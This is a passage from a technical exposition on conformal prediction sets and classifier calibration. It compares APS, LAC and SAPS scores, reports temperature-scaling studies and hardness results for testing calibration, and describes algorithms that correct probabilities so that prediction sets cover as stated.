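The correct classifier's APS threshold equals the nominal level because its scores are uniform between 0 and 1. If the true label is impala, which happens 60% of the time, the score is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. If it is gazelle, which happens 30% of the time, the score is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. If it is hartebeest, which happens 10% of the time, the score is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. So 90% of the scores are below 0.9. Romano and colleagues note that the scores are uniform for any true probabilities, so the threshold approaches 1−α as the held-out sample grows.

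Full calibration is enough for this result, so an APS threshold far from 1−α is a sign of miscalibration. With 500 examples and calibrated probabilities, the threshold should usually be within about 0.027 of 0.90. A threshold of 0.98 would mean the plain cumulative rule at the 90% level misses the true label too often, as it did with the overconfident classifier.

This check requires the random number U. Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.99 for every input, and its probabilities are correct. Without U, every score is still at least 0.99, and so is the threshold. LAC thresholds have no such reference value, because even with true probabilities they depend on how hard the inputs are.

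Probabilities can be miscalibrated even when the threshold is near 1−α. Suppose one in eight antelope photographs gets the overconfident vector and the rest get the underconfident one. The APS threshold is then 0.897, close to the nominal 0.9, although every vector is wrong. The sets contain the true label for 57% of the first group and 95% of the second. The threshold reflects only the errors that remain after averaging over all inputs at one nominal level.

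### Temperature scaling can enlarge the sets

Developers often apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction, hoping that better probabilities will give better sets. Dabah and Tirer tested this on six combinations of dataset and classifier, with a 90% coverage target. They fitted the temperature on 10% of the held-out images, set the conformal threshold on another 10%, and measured the results on the rest, over 100 random splits. The arrows show the change from before to after temperature scaling. The worst-class gap is the average distance from 90% coverage among the 5% of classes furthest from it.

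| Dataset and classifier | T | LAC, labels per set | APS, labels per set | APS worst-class gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
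| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

Marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% throughout, as the theorem predicts. LAC sets hardly changed, but APS sets grew in all six cases, by 72% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100. About a third of the images got larger sets, so a few extreme images don't explain that increase. About half kept the same size, and the few sets that shrank did so by less than the others grew. On CIFAR-10, where the classifiers were right about 95% of the time, one label was usually enough, so set sizes had little room to change.

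The larger APS sets had more even coverage across classes than LAC's smaller sets, a difference that average coverage doesn't measure. Temperature scaling had no consistent effect on LAC's worst-class gaps, which were between 23 and 26 points on ImageNet.

To explain the growth, Dabah and Tirer first show that flattening lowers the running totals of the probabilities. The held-out scores are running totals, so the APS threshold falls too. A new input's set grows if its running total falls by more than the threshold does.

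Suppose the threshold comes from a hard image with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) whose true label ranks third. If we ignore the random number, the threshold is 0.9. An easy image with probabilities (0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) needs only one label to reach it. At T = 2, the hard image's first three probabilities sum to 0.84, which becomes the new threshold. But the easy image's top probability falls to 0.72, so its set needs a second label.

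Dabah and Tirer argue that this is the typical case. At a high nominal level, the threshold comes from hard-to-classify images whose probabilities are already fairly flat, while most new images have one dominant label. Their proof covers only small steps from a hard image's vector towards a more confident one, and assumes that the same image sets the threshold before and after scaling. Their measurements are therefore stronger evidence for the growth than their theory is. Dabah and Tirer do not explain the improvement in class coverage.

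### Sharper probabilities and smaller sets

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, also found larger prediction sets with six methods of improving calibration. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 at the 90% coverage level, the uncorrected classifier had an ECE of 8.8 points and APS sets averaging 4.9 labels. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, a Bayesian method and vector scaling, which adjusts each label's score separately, all reduced ECE to around 4 points but increased the average set size to between 6.7 and 7.8 labels. Two methods that change the training gave sets of about 12 labels, though retraining may have changed more than the calibration.

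When Xi and colleagues instead sharpened the probabilities of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, by lowering its temperature from 1.3 to 0.5, its average APS set shrank from about 20 labels to 5. Coverage did not fall, because the threshold rose to compensate.

Errors on unlikely labels can explain why this helps. Suppose half of all images show antelopes and have the overconfident vector (0.94, 0.06, 0.00). The other half come from the earlier example with 1,000 labels, where the ten plausible labels have a total predicted probability of only 0.80 and the remaining 0.20 is spread over 990 labels that are never true.

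To reach 90% coverage overall, APS needs a threshold of 0.98, because most antelope sets have to include gazelle. For the other images, the last 0.18 of probability has to come from impossible labels, so the sets grow to about 900 labels each. At T = 0.5, the impossible labels' combined probability falls from 20% to less than 0.01%. The threshold rises to 0.9996, but the sets for the other images now average fewer than eight labels. Coverage also becomes more even, going from 80% and 100% in the two halves to 87% and 93%.

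Xi and colleagues also propose choosing the temperature to make the sets small, by minimising the average squared distance between the threshold and the true label's score. For six ImageNet classifiers, this gave temperatures between 0.52 and 0.79 and reduced the average APS set from 11.0 labels to 5.0, with coverage still at 90%. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, where ResNet50's sets shrank from 5.6 labels to 5.3.

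Probabilities scaled to make prediction sets small are badly calibrated. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling gave an ECE of 3.0 points and sets averaging 12.3 labels. Choosing the temperature for small sets reduced the average to 4.8 labels but gave a reported ECE of 47.8 points. That ECE looks too high, because the classifier is right about 76% of the time and overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above about 24 points. A version of Platt scaling fitted for set size had a more plausible ECE of 19.2 points and sets averaging 2.6 labels.

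When Xi and colleagues sharpened the probabilities with temperatures of 0.2 and below, APS sets grew again and their coverage exceeded the nominal level. The computer rounds very small probabilities to zero, so many labels end up with the same running total, and all of them can fall within the threshold. Xi and colleagues also prove that an upper limit on the average set size falls as the temperature falls, but this doesn't guarantee smaller sets, because the average could still rise while staying under the limit.

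The two groups of researchers disagree about whether sharpening harms conditional coverage, but they measured it differently. Dabah and Tirer measured coverage by class and found that it became more even as the temperature rose. Xi and colleagues grouped sets by size and took the group whose coverage was furthest from 90%. By this measure, the best temperature was usually below 1, and choosing the temperature to make sets small reduced the worst gap for a ResNet50 from 3.3 points to 2.5. Both findings can be true, since a rare class can have low coverage even if every size group has the right average coverage. A developer has to decide which kind of coverage matters before choosing a temperature.

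### Why LAC hardly responds

Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, cite the general fact that two scores give the same conformal prediction sets if they put all pairs of inputs and labels in the same order. For example, squaring every probability would ruin the calibration, but LAC would return the same sets.

Temperature scaling is slightly different because it rescales the probabilities of each input to sum to 1. It never changes the order of labels within an input, but it can change their order across inputs. Park and colleagues give an example with two inputs:

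| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |
| After strong flattening | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | about 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

With the original probabilities, a threshold low enough to include the second label of input 2 also includes all three labels of input 1. After flattening, a threshold of 2/5 includes the first two labels of input 2 and none of the labels of input 1, which no fixed threshold could do with the original probabilities.

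Such changes of order seem to have little effect on LAC's average set size in trained classifiers. They have no effect in the mixture of antelopes and 1,000-label images, where LAC returns two labels for each antelope and ten for each other image, both before and after sharpening. It never includes the impossible labels, because each has a lower probability than every plausible label it needs to include.

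Better probabilities can still make prediction sets smaller. When Park and colleagues built fixed-threshold sets for a ResNet on ImageNet at the 99% level, temperature scaling noticeably shrank the largest sets. Xi and colleagues found that LAC sets were usually smallest at temperatures near 1 and that strongly sharpening the probabilities made the sets larger.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) identifies precisely which errors matter by giving each set a loss equal to its number of labels, plus a penalty of 1/λ if it misses the true label. Including a label with true probability p adds 1 to the loss and reduces the expected penalty by p/λ, so it is worthwhile when p is at least λ. LAC at threshold λ therefore has the lowest possible expected loss when it uses the true probabilities.

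A wrong probability raises the cost only if it puts a label on the wrong side of λ. The increase for that label is

$$\left|\,1 - \frac{p}{\lambda}\,\right|.$$

Suppose λ = 0.2 and a label's true probability is 0.3. Predicting 0.15 excludes the label, a loss equivalent to half a label. Predicting 0.9 does no harm because LAC still includes it, even though the error is four times as large. LAC can therefore work well with poorly calibrated probabilities, as long as they separate the labels worth including from the rest.

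Even perfect probabilities don't give LAC conditional coverage, as the murky photographs showed. Romano and colleagues simulated data with ten labels, so they knew the true probabilities. With those probabilities, APS had valid conditional coverage, but LAC's was well below 90%. APS also came close to 90% with estimated probabilities, especially those from a support vector classifier. But having the true probabilities is a stronger requirement than calibration, which the earlier predictor met while ignoring its inputs.

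### A score based on ranks

Huang and colleagues tested whether APS needs the probabilities by replacing every probability in the score with the same constant, so that only a label's rank mattered. On ImageNet at the 90% level, this reduced the average set size for the Inception classifier from 88.2 labels to 6.3.

A drawback of using only ranks is that a clear photograph and a blurred one get prediction sets of almost the same size. If the true label is among the top k labels at least 90% of the time, but among the top k−1 less than 90% of the time, every input gets a set of either k or k−1 labels.

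The result also shows that raising a classifier's temperature can't enlarge its APS sets indefinitely. At a very high temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal, so APS depends almost entirely on ranks. Dabah and Tirer's ResNet152 had the true label among its top five for 94% of ImageNet images, so at such a temperature its sets would average at most five labels, compared with 6.3 before temperature scaling and 11.1 after it.

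To let sets vary between inputs, Huang and colleagues propose sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS), which keep only the top probability. For a label of rank r,

$$s_{\text{SAPS}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} U\,\hat p_{(1)}(x) & \text{if } r = 1, \\ \hat p_{(1)}(x) + (r - 2 + U)\,\lambda & \text{if } r \ge 2, \end{cases}$$

where λ is now the weight of each further rank. If λ = 0.1 and the conformal threshold is 1.05, an input with a top probability of 0.95 gets two labels and one with 0.55 gets six. Each 10 points of confidence removes one label.

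Across twelve classifiers on ImageNet at the 90% level, APS sets averaged 21.0 labels and SAPS sets averaged 3.0. RAPS, a version of APS that penalizes low-ranked labels, averaged 3.3. Including the second to fifth probabilities in SAPS generally made the sets larger, which suggests that those probabilities added more noise than information. For ResNeXt-101, the average grew from 1.80 labels to 2.42.

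SAPS responded differently to temperature. Huang and colleagues tried twelve temperatures with a ResNet152 on ImageNet, and T = 1.3 gave both the smallest sets and the lowest ECE. APS adds up probabilities down the whole ranking, so raising the temperature moves probability into a long tail of labels that its sets may have to include. SAPS adds a fixed λ for each lower rank instead, so temperature affects its scores only through the top probability, whose accuracy is what ECE measures.

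The extremes also explain why a moderate temperature works best. At a very low temperature, every top probability is close to 1, and at a very high one, each is close to 1 divided by the number of labels. In both cases the top probability no longer distinguishes easy inputs from hard ones, so SAPS becomes the method that uses only ranks.

A test of one classifier at twelve temperatures is weak evidence that the calibrated temperature is always best for SAPS. Xi and colleagues also tested SAPS on six ImageNet classifiers, and their sharpened probabilities usually gave smaller sets. Sharpening helped most when the weight λ was badly chosen. With λ = 0.005, it reduced the average set from 28.9 labels to 21.5. With λ = 0.1, which gave much smaller sets even without sharpening, the average fell only from 3.0 to 2.9, and the sets of two classifiers grew.

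### Scores that use more than the probabilities

More recent work adds information that the probabilities lack. A network's raw scores become probabilities through a formula that ignores their overall level, so adding 10 to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, use this level as a measure of how familiar an input is to the network. With raw scores $z_k$, they compute

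$$-F(x) = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)},$$

where F is called the free energy, a term from physics. They found two CIFAR-100 images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The true label ranked first for one and 27th for the other. The probabilities hardly distinguished the two images, but −F was 32.5 for the easy one and 14.1 for the hard one.

Their method multiplies a score such as APS by a version of −F that is smoothed to stay positive. This is equivalent to giving each input its own threshold. For these two images, the hard one's threshold would be about 2.3 times as high as the easy one's, so its set could include more labels. The rank argument still applies because the multiplier is part of the score and doesn't depend on the held-out labels.

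The benefit depended on the nominal level. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average APS set grew slightly at the 90% level, from 1.60 labels to 1.66. At the 99% level it shrank from 39.1 labels to 32.9, and SAPS sets shrank by a similar proportion. The plain APS sets at 90% were much smaller than the 9.1 labels that Xi and colleagues measured for a ResNet50, so the networks or their settings must have differed, and only comparisons within each study are meaningful. The 99% results still show that the probabilities can lack useful information, which no method that recalibrates only the probability vector can recover.

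### Separate probabilities for separate uses

Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures, one to calibrate the probabilities that users see and another to adjust the prediction sets, because calibration and small sets can require different temperatures. Developers can use the data that fitted the first temperature to estimate how set size and class coverage change with the second, and keep separate examples for computing the conformal threshold.

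Users may still need calibrated probabilities when they have a conformal set. The 90% guarantee is an average over inputs, so it doesn't distinguish a set that is almost certain to contain the true label from one that has a substantial chance of missing it. Summing the calibrated probabilities of the labels in a set estimates that set's chance of containing the true label, even if the developer used a different temperature to build the set. But this estimate is only reliable under full calibration, and temperature scaling usually falls well short of that, so the estimate can be wrong while the conformal guarantee still holds.

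## How can probabilities be corrected so that the sets cover as stated?

A developer can correct probabilities for particular set-building rules without fully calibrating the probabilities. For each rule, the developer only needs to remove each label's average error over the cases where that label enters the set. One algorithm does this for a stream of inputs, and a similar correction works on a fixed set of held-out data. Another method, conformal temperature scaling, starts from a conformal set and adjusts the probabilities to match it.

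### Full calibration takes too much data to test

Full calibration concerns inputs that share the same probability vector, and the number of possible vectors grows quickly with the number of labels. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three labels, 92,378 for ten, and about 43 trillion for 100.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove that no test can avoid this. Suppose two classifiers output vectors from the same very long list, each vector equally often. For the first classifier, the true label is drawn anew each time using the probabilities in the vector, so the classifier is fully calibrated. For the second, the label is drawn once for each vector and then fixed. All photographs with the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might then be gazelles, which makes the second classifier badly miscalibrated. But data from the two classifiers look the same until some vector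 appears twice.

The first repeat comes after roughly the square root of the number of vectors, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With 43 trillion vectors, it still takes nearly 8 million labelled examples to have an even chance of one repeat. In the proof, the list of vectors grows exponentially with the number of labels K. A test that reliably separates fully calibrated classifiers from those at a distance of at least ε from full calibration therefore needs

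$$n \ge \left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(K-1)/2}$$

examples, where c is a constant and K is large enough. The distance is the average total change in the probabilities that would make the classifier fully calibrated.

This is a worst case, and a classifier that outputs only a few different vectors is easy to test. The easiest to test is the predictor that always outputs the overall label frequencies. Calibration alone is a poor goal for a correction, because replacing any classifier with that predictor would achieve it. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum therefore require that a correction not increase the squared error, which compares each probability with 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. Replacing a good classifier with the overall frequencies would increase this error.

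### Calibrating every group of labels

Between full calibration and the weak one-label kinds, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose projected smooth calibration. They start from a formula that covers many kinds of calibration at once:

$$\text{error} = \max_{w}\left|\,E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(\hat p(X))\,\big(\mathbf{1}[Y=k]-\hat p_k(X)\big)\right]\right|.$$

Each weight $w_k$ is a function of the vector and takes values between −1 and 1. The kind of calibration depends on which weights the maximum includes, and allowing every such function gives full calibration. The coverage gap has the same form, with a weight of 1 for each label in the set and 0 for the rest.

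Projected smooth calibration allows weights of the form $w_k = \phi_k(a_k \cdot \hat p)$. Here $a_k$ is a list of K numbers between −1 and 1, $a_k \cdot \hat p$ is the sum of the predicted probabilities, each multiplied by its number in $a_k$, and $\phi_k$ is a function that changes no faster than its input. If $a_k$ is 1 for cat and dog and 0 for every other label, $a_k \cdot \hat p$ is the predicted probability that a photograph shows an animal. If the error is small, this probability is close to a perfectly calibrated forecast of "animal", and the same holds for every other group of labels.

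The number of examples and the computing time needed to check the condition are both $K^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. This is polynomial in the number of labels $K$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but the exponent grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With 1,000 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound would be $10^{30}$ if the unstated constant in the exponent were 1. Limiting the groups to at most $m$ labels replaces $K$ with $m$ in the $K^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ term. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum also prove, under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, that no method runs in time polynomial in both $K$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

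The smoothness requirement causes a further difficulty for prediction sets. A fixed threshold switches a label's weight from 0 to 1 at a single point, and projected smooth calibration doesn't allow such jumps. A weight that rises from 0 to 1 over a width h is 1/h times an allowed weight, so an error of ε becomes at most ε/h. With h = 0.05, limiting this part of the coverage gap to at most 2 percentage points requires ε = 0.001, which makes the exponent in the algorithm's complexity proportional to 1,000. This limit doesn't account for inputs with a probability just below the threshold.

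Allowing the jumps for all groups and thresholds doesn't help. Decision calibration, the requirement from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, allows these jumps and needs only a moderate number of examples. But Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that, under the same kind of assumption, finding its violations takes more than polynomial time, even for decision makers with two actions.

The difficulty comes from handling every group and every threshold at once. Someone who knows which rule will build the sets needs to check only K weights, one per label, and each check is a simple average.

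### What binning can guarantee for two labels

With two labels, only one probability needs correcting, because the two sum to one. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, asked which corrections are guaranteed to work without any assumption about the data or the classifier. They require that, with probability at least 1−δ, a corrected probability is within ε of the actual frequency of the label among inputs that receive that probability, and that ε shrinks to zero as the held-out sample grows.

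Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't give this guarantee. Both turn different scores into different probabilities, so if the scores vary continuously, no two inputs share a corrected probability, and we can't count how often a label occurs among inputs with the same one. For δ = 0.1, the paper's argument implies that the guaranteed ε can't go below 0.2, however large the held-out sample. This is the same obstacle as in the birthday argument, but here it arises with only two labels.

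Despite this result, temperature scaling may still work well on a particular classifier. If the actual frequency changes gradually with the score, a developer can learn a good deal about the frequency at one score from data at nearby scores. But gradual change is an assumption about the data, and the guarantee has to hold without such assumptions.

Histogram binning does give the guarantee. It divides the scores into B bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of held-out examples there that have the label. If bin b has $N_b$ examples, and the variance of their outcomes (1 or 0) is $V_b$, then with probability at least 1−δ the error in every bin is at most

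$$\sqrt{\frac{2V_b\ln(3B/\delta)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\delta)}{N_b}.$$

With ten bins of 1,000 examples each and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 points in a bin where half the examples have the label. In a bin where 99% have it, the limit is below 3 points because the variance is much smaller. Gupta and colleagues recommend using separate examples to choose bin edges that put about the same number of examples in each bin, because a nearly empty bin has a very loose limit.

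A clear photograph and a less clear one get the same probability if they fall in the same bin. Using more bins keeps more of the classifier's distinctions but leaves fewer examples in each bin.

This restriction doesn't apply to prediction sets. As Gupta and colleagues note, split conformal prediction also works for continuous scores, because its coverage is an average over all inputs.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues consider cases where calibration itself can't be achieved. Still with two labels, they measure how much a decision maker could gain by adjusting the probabilities before acting on them. The largest possible gain can be estimated if the adjustments have to keep the probabilities in order, but no finite sample is enough if every adjustment is allowed, or even every gradual one. They also prove that isotonic regression does about as well as the best order-preserving adjustment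 for a broad class of decision makers at once. The guarantee is about losses rather than coverage, but it is a reason to prefer isotonic regression when there are two labels and plenty of data.

A developer with more than two labels can bin each label's probability separately. The resulting probabilities are approximately class-wise calibrated, which is enough for the fixed-threshold rule but not for the cumulative rule. They may no longer sum to 1, but the fixed-threshold rule doesn't need them to, because its coverage gap is a sum of separate errors for each label. Rescaling them to sum to 1 can undo the correction.

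### An algorithm that targets the labels in the sets

Noarov and colleagues correct exactly the errors that contribute to the coverage gap. Their algorithm produces a probability vector for each input in a stream. Before it starts, the developer gives it one or more set-building rules, such as the cumulative rule at the 90% level. The algorithm only needs to be able to compute which labels each rule would include for a given vector.

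For every rule and label, the algorithm defines an event: "this rule includes this label". The aim is that, over all the rounds in which an event occurs, the label's predicted probability is right on average. This is inclusion-conditional unbiasedness. Each round has five steps:

1. A new input arrives.
2. The algorithm gives each event a weight that depends on the errors so far. Events with a large accumulated error get more weight, and the direction of the error counts too.
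3. It chooses a probability distribution over vectors for which the weighted error is expected to be almost zero or better, whatever the true label turns out to be.
4. It draws one vector at random from that distribution, and the rules turn the vector into sets.
5. The true label arrives, and the algorithm adds the new errors to its totals.

Suppose gazelle has been in the sets for 200 photographs with an average probability of 0.3, but only 40 of those photographs showed gazelles. The probabilities add up to 60, so the accumulated error is 20. In the next rounds, the algorithm favours vectors that give gazelle a lower probability when it is in the set, or that keep it out of the set.

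Step 4 uses a random draw because a small change in the vector can change the set. Suppose there are two labels and the sets come from the cumulative rule at the 50% level, which then always returns only the top label. If the algorithm chose its vector without randomness, an opponent could work out the vector in advance and always make the other label true. Anticipated coverage would be at least 50%, but realized coverage would be zero. Suppose the algorithm instead picks (0.51, 0.49) or (0.49, 0.51) with equal probability. Anticipated coverage is then 51%. The opponent has to choose the true label before the draw, so the set contains that label half the time and realized coverage is 50%.

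The minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that a suitable distribution exists in every round. If the opponent had to announce the probability of each label first, the algorithm could predict those probabilities and have no expected error. By the theorem, the algorithm does just as well moving first if it can randomize. In practice, the algorithm solves this game approximately, with a tolerance that shrinks over the rounds.

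### How fast the coverage gap shrinks

Noarov and colleagues prove a limit on the gap for every rule the developer supplied. Write n for the number of rounds, R for the number of rules, $n_k$ for the expected number of rounds in which the set includes label k, and L for $\ln(KRn)$. Then the expected size of the coverage gap is at most of the order of

$$\frac{K L}{n}+\frac{\sqrt{L}}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{n_k}.$$

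Since no $n_k$ can exceed $n$, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a factor of $K$ and logarithmic factors. Realized coverage therefore approaches $1-\alpha$ for the cumulative rule with random inclusion of the last label. Without randomization, coverage can fall below $1-\alpha$ by at most the remaining gap.

Small sets make the limit tighter. If the sets contain m labels on average, the $n_k$ add up to mn, and the sum of their square roots is at most $\sqrt{Kmn}$. The main term is then

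$$\sqrt{\frac{K m L}{n}}.$$

The theorem's constants are unspecified, but if they are all 1, the limit on the coverage gap is about 5 percentage points with ten labels, two per set and 100,000 rounds. With 1,000 labels and five per set, it is about 11 points even after ten million rounds. The actual gap may be far smaller, because the limit holds even for the worst possible sequence of inputs and labels. Still, a conformal threshold from 500 examples has the same coverage guarantee with ten labels as with 1,000, so the conformal method has a much stronger guarantee for average coverage alone.

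The algorithm is more attractive when several people use the same probabilities. One may want 80% sets, another 95% sets, and a third may want sets that avoid labels with serious consequences. Each of their rules adds K events, but the limit depends on the number of rules only through a logarithm. In the ten-label example, using 100 rules instead of one raises the limit from about 5 points to 6. A correction made for one rule at one level provides no such limit for the others.

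### Groups, set sizes and informative predictions

The same algorithm can guarantee coverage for parts of the data if the developer adds more specific events, such as "the set includes gazelle and the photograph comes from this reserve" or "the set includes gazelle and has two labels". For a cumulative rule with random inclusion, coverage then approaches 1−α within each reserve and among sets of each size. The groups may overlap, so a photograph can count towards both its reserve and the group of all pictures taken at night.

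The limit on the error is larger for groups that appear less often. For a group that makes up 1% of the rounds, it is about ten times the limit for all rounds together. An event can depend on the input, the vector and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not on the current true label, which the algorithm hasn't yet received. Developers therefore can't use events to guarantee coverage among all photographs that really show gazelles.

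Noarov and colleagues also use a second model, which they call a booster, to find events. The booster searches past rounds for kinds of input on which the sets have covered too much or too little, and the algorithm then corrects its predictions for those inputs.

None of these conditions makes the probabilities informative. For example, a predictor that outputs the correct overall frequencies for every input satisfies the basic condition. To use what a trained classifier has learned, the developer can give the algorithm the classifier's probability vectors along with the inputs, and add events that combine the two predictions, such as "the algorithm gives gazelle about 0.3 and the classifier gives it about 0.6". If more than 30% of those rounds are gazelles, the classifier's probability contained information that the algorithm's lacked, and correcting the error uses that information.

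With these events, the algorithm's squared error is no higher than the classifier's, apart from an amount that shrinks over time. If the developer supplies several classifiers, the algorithm matches the best of them. However, this takes many events. With probabilities rounded to multiples of 0.05, the algorithm's probability and the classifier's can each take 21 values, which gives 441 combinations for each label and classifier.

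### What the algorithm needs from its users

The algorithm has to receive the true label after every round, and its guarantee does not apply to rounds without labels. A weather service learns by evening whether it rained, but a hospital may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis and may never get one for patients it sends home.

The set-building rules also have to be known in advance. An event has to be available by the start of the round in which it counts, so a developer can add a rule later and the guarantee will apply to it from then on. Someone who applies a new rule to old probabilities gets no guarantee.

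Random vectors are awkward for some uses because the same photograph submitted twice can get different probabilities and different sets, even if the rule itself includes no randomness. A patient might reasonably object to a diagnosis list that depends on a random draw. The draw protects against an opponent who chooses the photographs, but opponents rarely choose ordinary photographs, so this protection may be worth little in many applications.

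Computation time is another obstacle. The time per round is polynomial in the number of labels and events, but it also grows with the number of rounds when events overlap, as they do whenever a set has two labels. Noarov and colleagues give proofs but no measurements on trained classifiers, so the size of the gap and the running time in practice remain open questions.

### Correcting a trained classifier on held-out data

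Many developers have a trained classifier and a fixed collection of labelled examples, with no stream of new labels. They can still correct the errors on included labels by repeating a simple update:

1. Build the sets from the current probabilities.
2. For each label, take the inputs whose set includes it and compute the label's actual frequency minus its average predicted probability.
3. Add this difference to the label's probability wherever the set includes the label.
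4. Replace each result with the nearest vector that has no negative entries and sums to 1.

In the earlier five-label classifier with two equally common inputs, A and B, only label 2 has an average error on the 90% sets that include it. Label 2 appears only in B's set, with a probability of 0.1, but never occurs for B. Subtracting 0.1 from its probability leaves B's vector with a total of 0.9. Adding 0.02 to every label then gives the nearest probability vector, (0.32, 0.02, 0.52, 0.08, 0.06).

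The cumulative rule now returns labels 1, 3 and 4 for B. Their predicted probabilities sum to 92%, and the set contains the true label 96% of the time. Nothing changes for A. Over both inputs, the coverage gap shrinks from −5 points to −3. The table shows two more updates, with ties going to the lower-numbered label. Its last column gives the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over A and B.

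| Updates | Set for A | Set for B | Anticipated coverage | Realized coverage | Gap, points | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 90.0% | 85.0% | −5.0 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 91.0% | 88.0% | −3.0 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 94.8% | 98.0% | +3.2 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 95.2% | 97.0% | +1.8 | 0.008 |

The second update changes no probability by more than about 1.2 points, but realized coverage rises by 10 points. The top two probabilities for A now sum to 0.888 instead of 0.9, so label 2 enters A's set. Each correction can change which labels are in the sets, and therefore which probability errors contribute to the coverage gap. This is why one pass isn't enough and why the gap doesn't shrink at every step.

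The squared difference does fall at every step, and this ensures that the procedure eventually works. Let $s_k$ be the share of inputs whose set includes label k, and $e_k$ the average error on those inputs. Moving a group of predictions by their average error lowers their mean squared error by the square of that average, so step 3 lowers the squared difference by $\sum_k s_k e_k^2$. Step 4 can only lower it further, because the true probabilities are themselves a vector that sums to 1. The coverage gap is $\sum_k s_k e_k$, and if the sets contain m labels on average,

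$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k e_k^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(\text{coverage gap})^2}{m}.$$

A large gap therefore forces a large improvement. The squared difference starts at no more than 2 and can't go below zero, so the gap can't stay above g for more than $2m/g^2$ updates. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum use the same argument for their general formula. A search procedure finds a weight function with an error of at least β, and each update lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to β²/K, so the process ends after at most on the order of K/β² updates.

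To correct the probabilities for a new input, the developer applies the stored updates in order. The prediction set from the original probabilities determines which labels get the first correction, the corrected probabilities give a second set, which determines the next correction, and so on. New inputs need to resemble the held-out examples, which the streaming algorithm doesn't require.

With real data, the average errors are estimates. If only 20 sets include a label with a true frequency of 10%, its measured frequency has a standard error of 6.7 points, and correcting the label's probability may do more harm than good. A developer should leave such rare labels uncorrected or correct several of them together. Reusing the same examples for many updates also fits the probabilities to chance errors in those examples, so a developer should use separate examples to decide when to stop.

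The final classifier in the table still covers A 100% of the time and B 94% of the time. Both exceed the nominal 90%, partly because the correction doesn't remove the cumulative rule's overshoot.

### A temperature for each input

Conformal temperature scaling, from Kazantsev and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It takes a set with guaranteed average coverage and adjusts the probabilities until they agree with it. First, the developer computes a conformal threshold on held-out examples at the chosen level 1−α. For each new input, the method then does the following:

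1. It builds the conformal set from the uncorrected probabilities.
2. If the set is empty or contains every label, it returns the probabilities unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it looks for the temperature at which the probabilities of the labels in the set sum to 1−α, or to the smallest possible total above that.
4. It returns the probabilities at this temperature.

Raising the temperature lowers the total probability of the most probable labels, so a bisection search can find the right temperature quickly. Each step computes the total at one temperature and halves the remaining range according to whether the total is too high or too low.

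The three antelope classifiers are an ideal case for this method. At the 90% level, the conformal set is impala and gazelle for all three. The overconfident classifier gives these two labels a total probability of almost 1, which a temperature of 4 lowers to 0.9. For the underconfident classifier, a temperature of 0.5 raises the total to 0.9. Both classifiers then output exactly the true probabilities, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This works because their original probabilities differ from the true ones only by a temperature, and because the conformal set happens to have exactly 90% coverage for the only kind of photograph in the example.

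If the corrected probabilities of the labels in the conformal set sum to exactly 1−α, the cumulative rule returns that same set, because reaching the total takes all of those labels and no others. Sets built from the corrected probabilities therefore have the conformal guarantee of average coverage.

One exception matters mainly when there are few labels. Raising the temperature can't lower a set's total probability below the set's share of all labels. If a conformal set contains all four options of a multiple-choice question, its total is 1 at any temperature. The method then returns the original vector, and if that vector gives one option a probability of 0.95, the cumulative rule returns only that option. The corrected probabilities can therefore cover less often than the conformal sets did.

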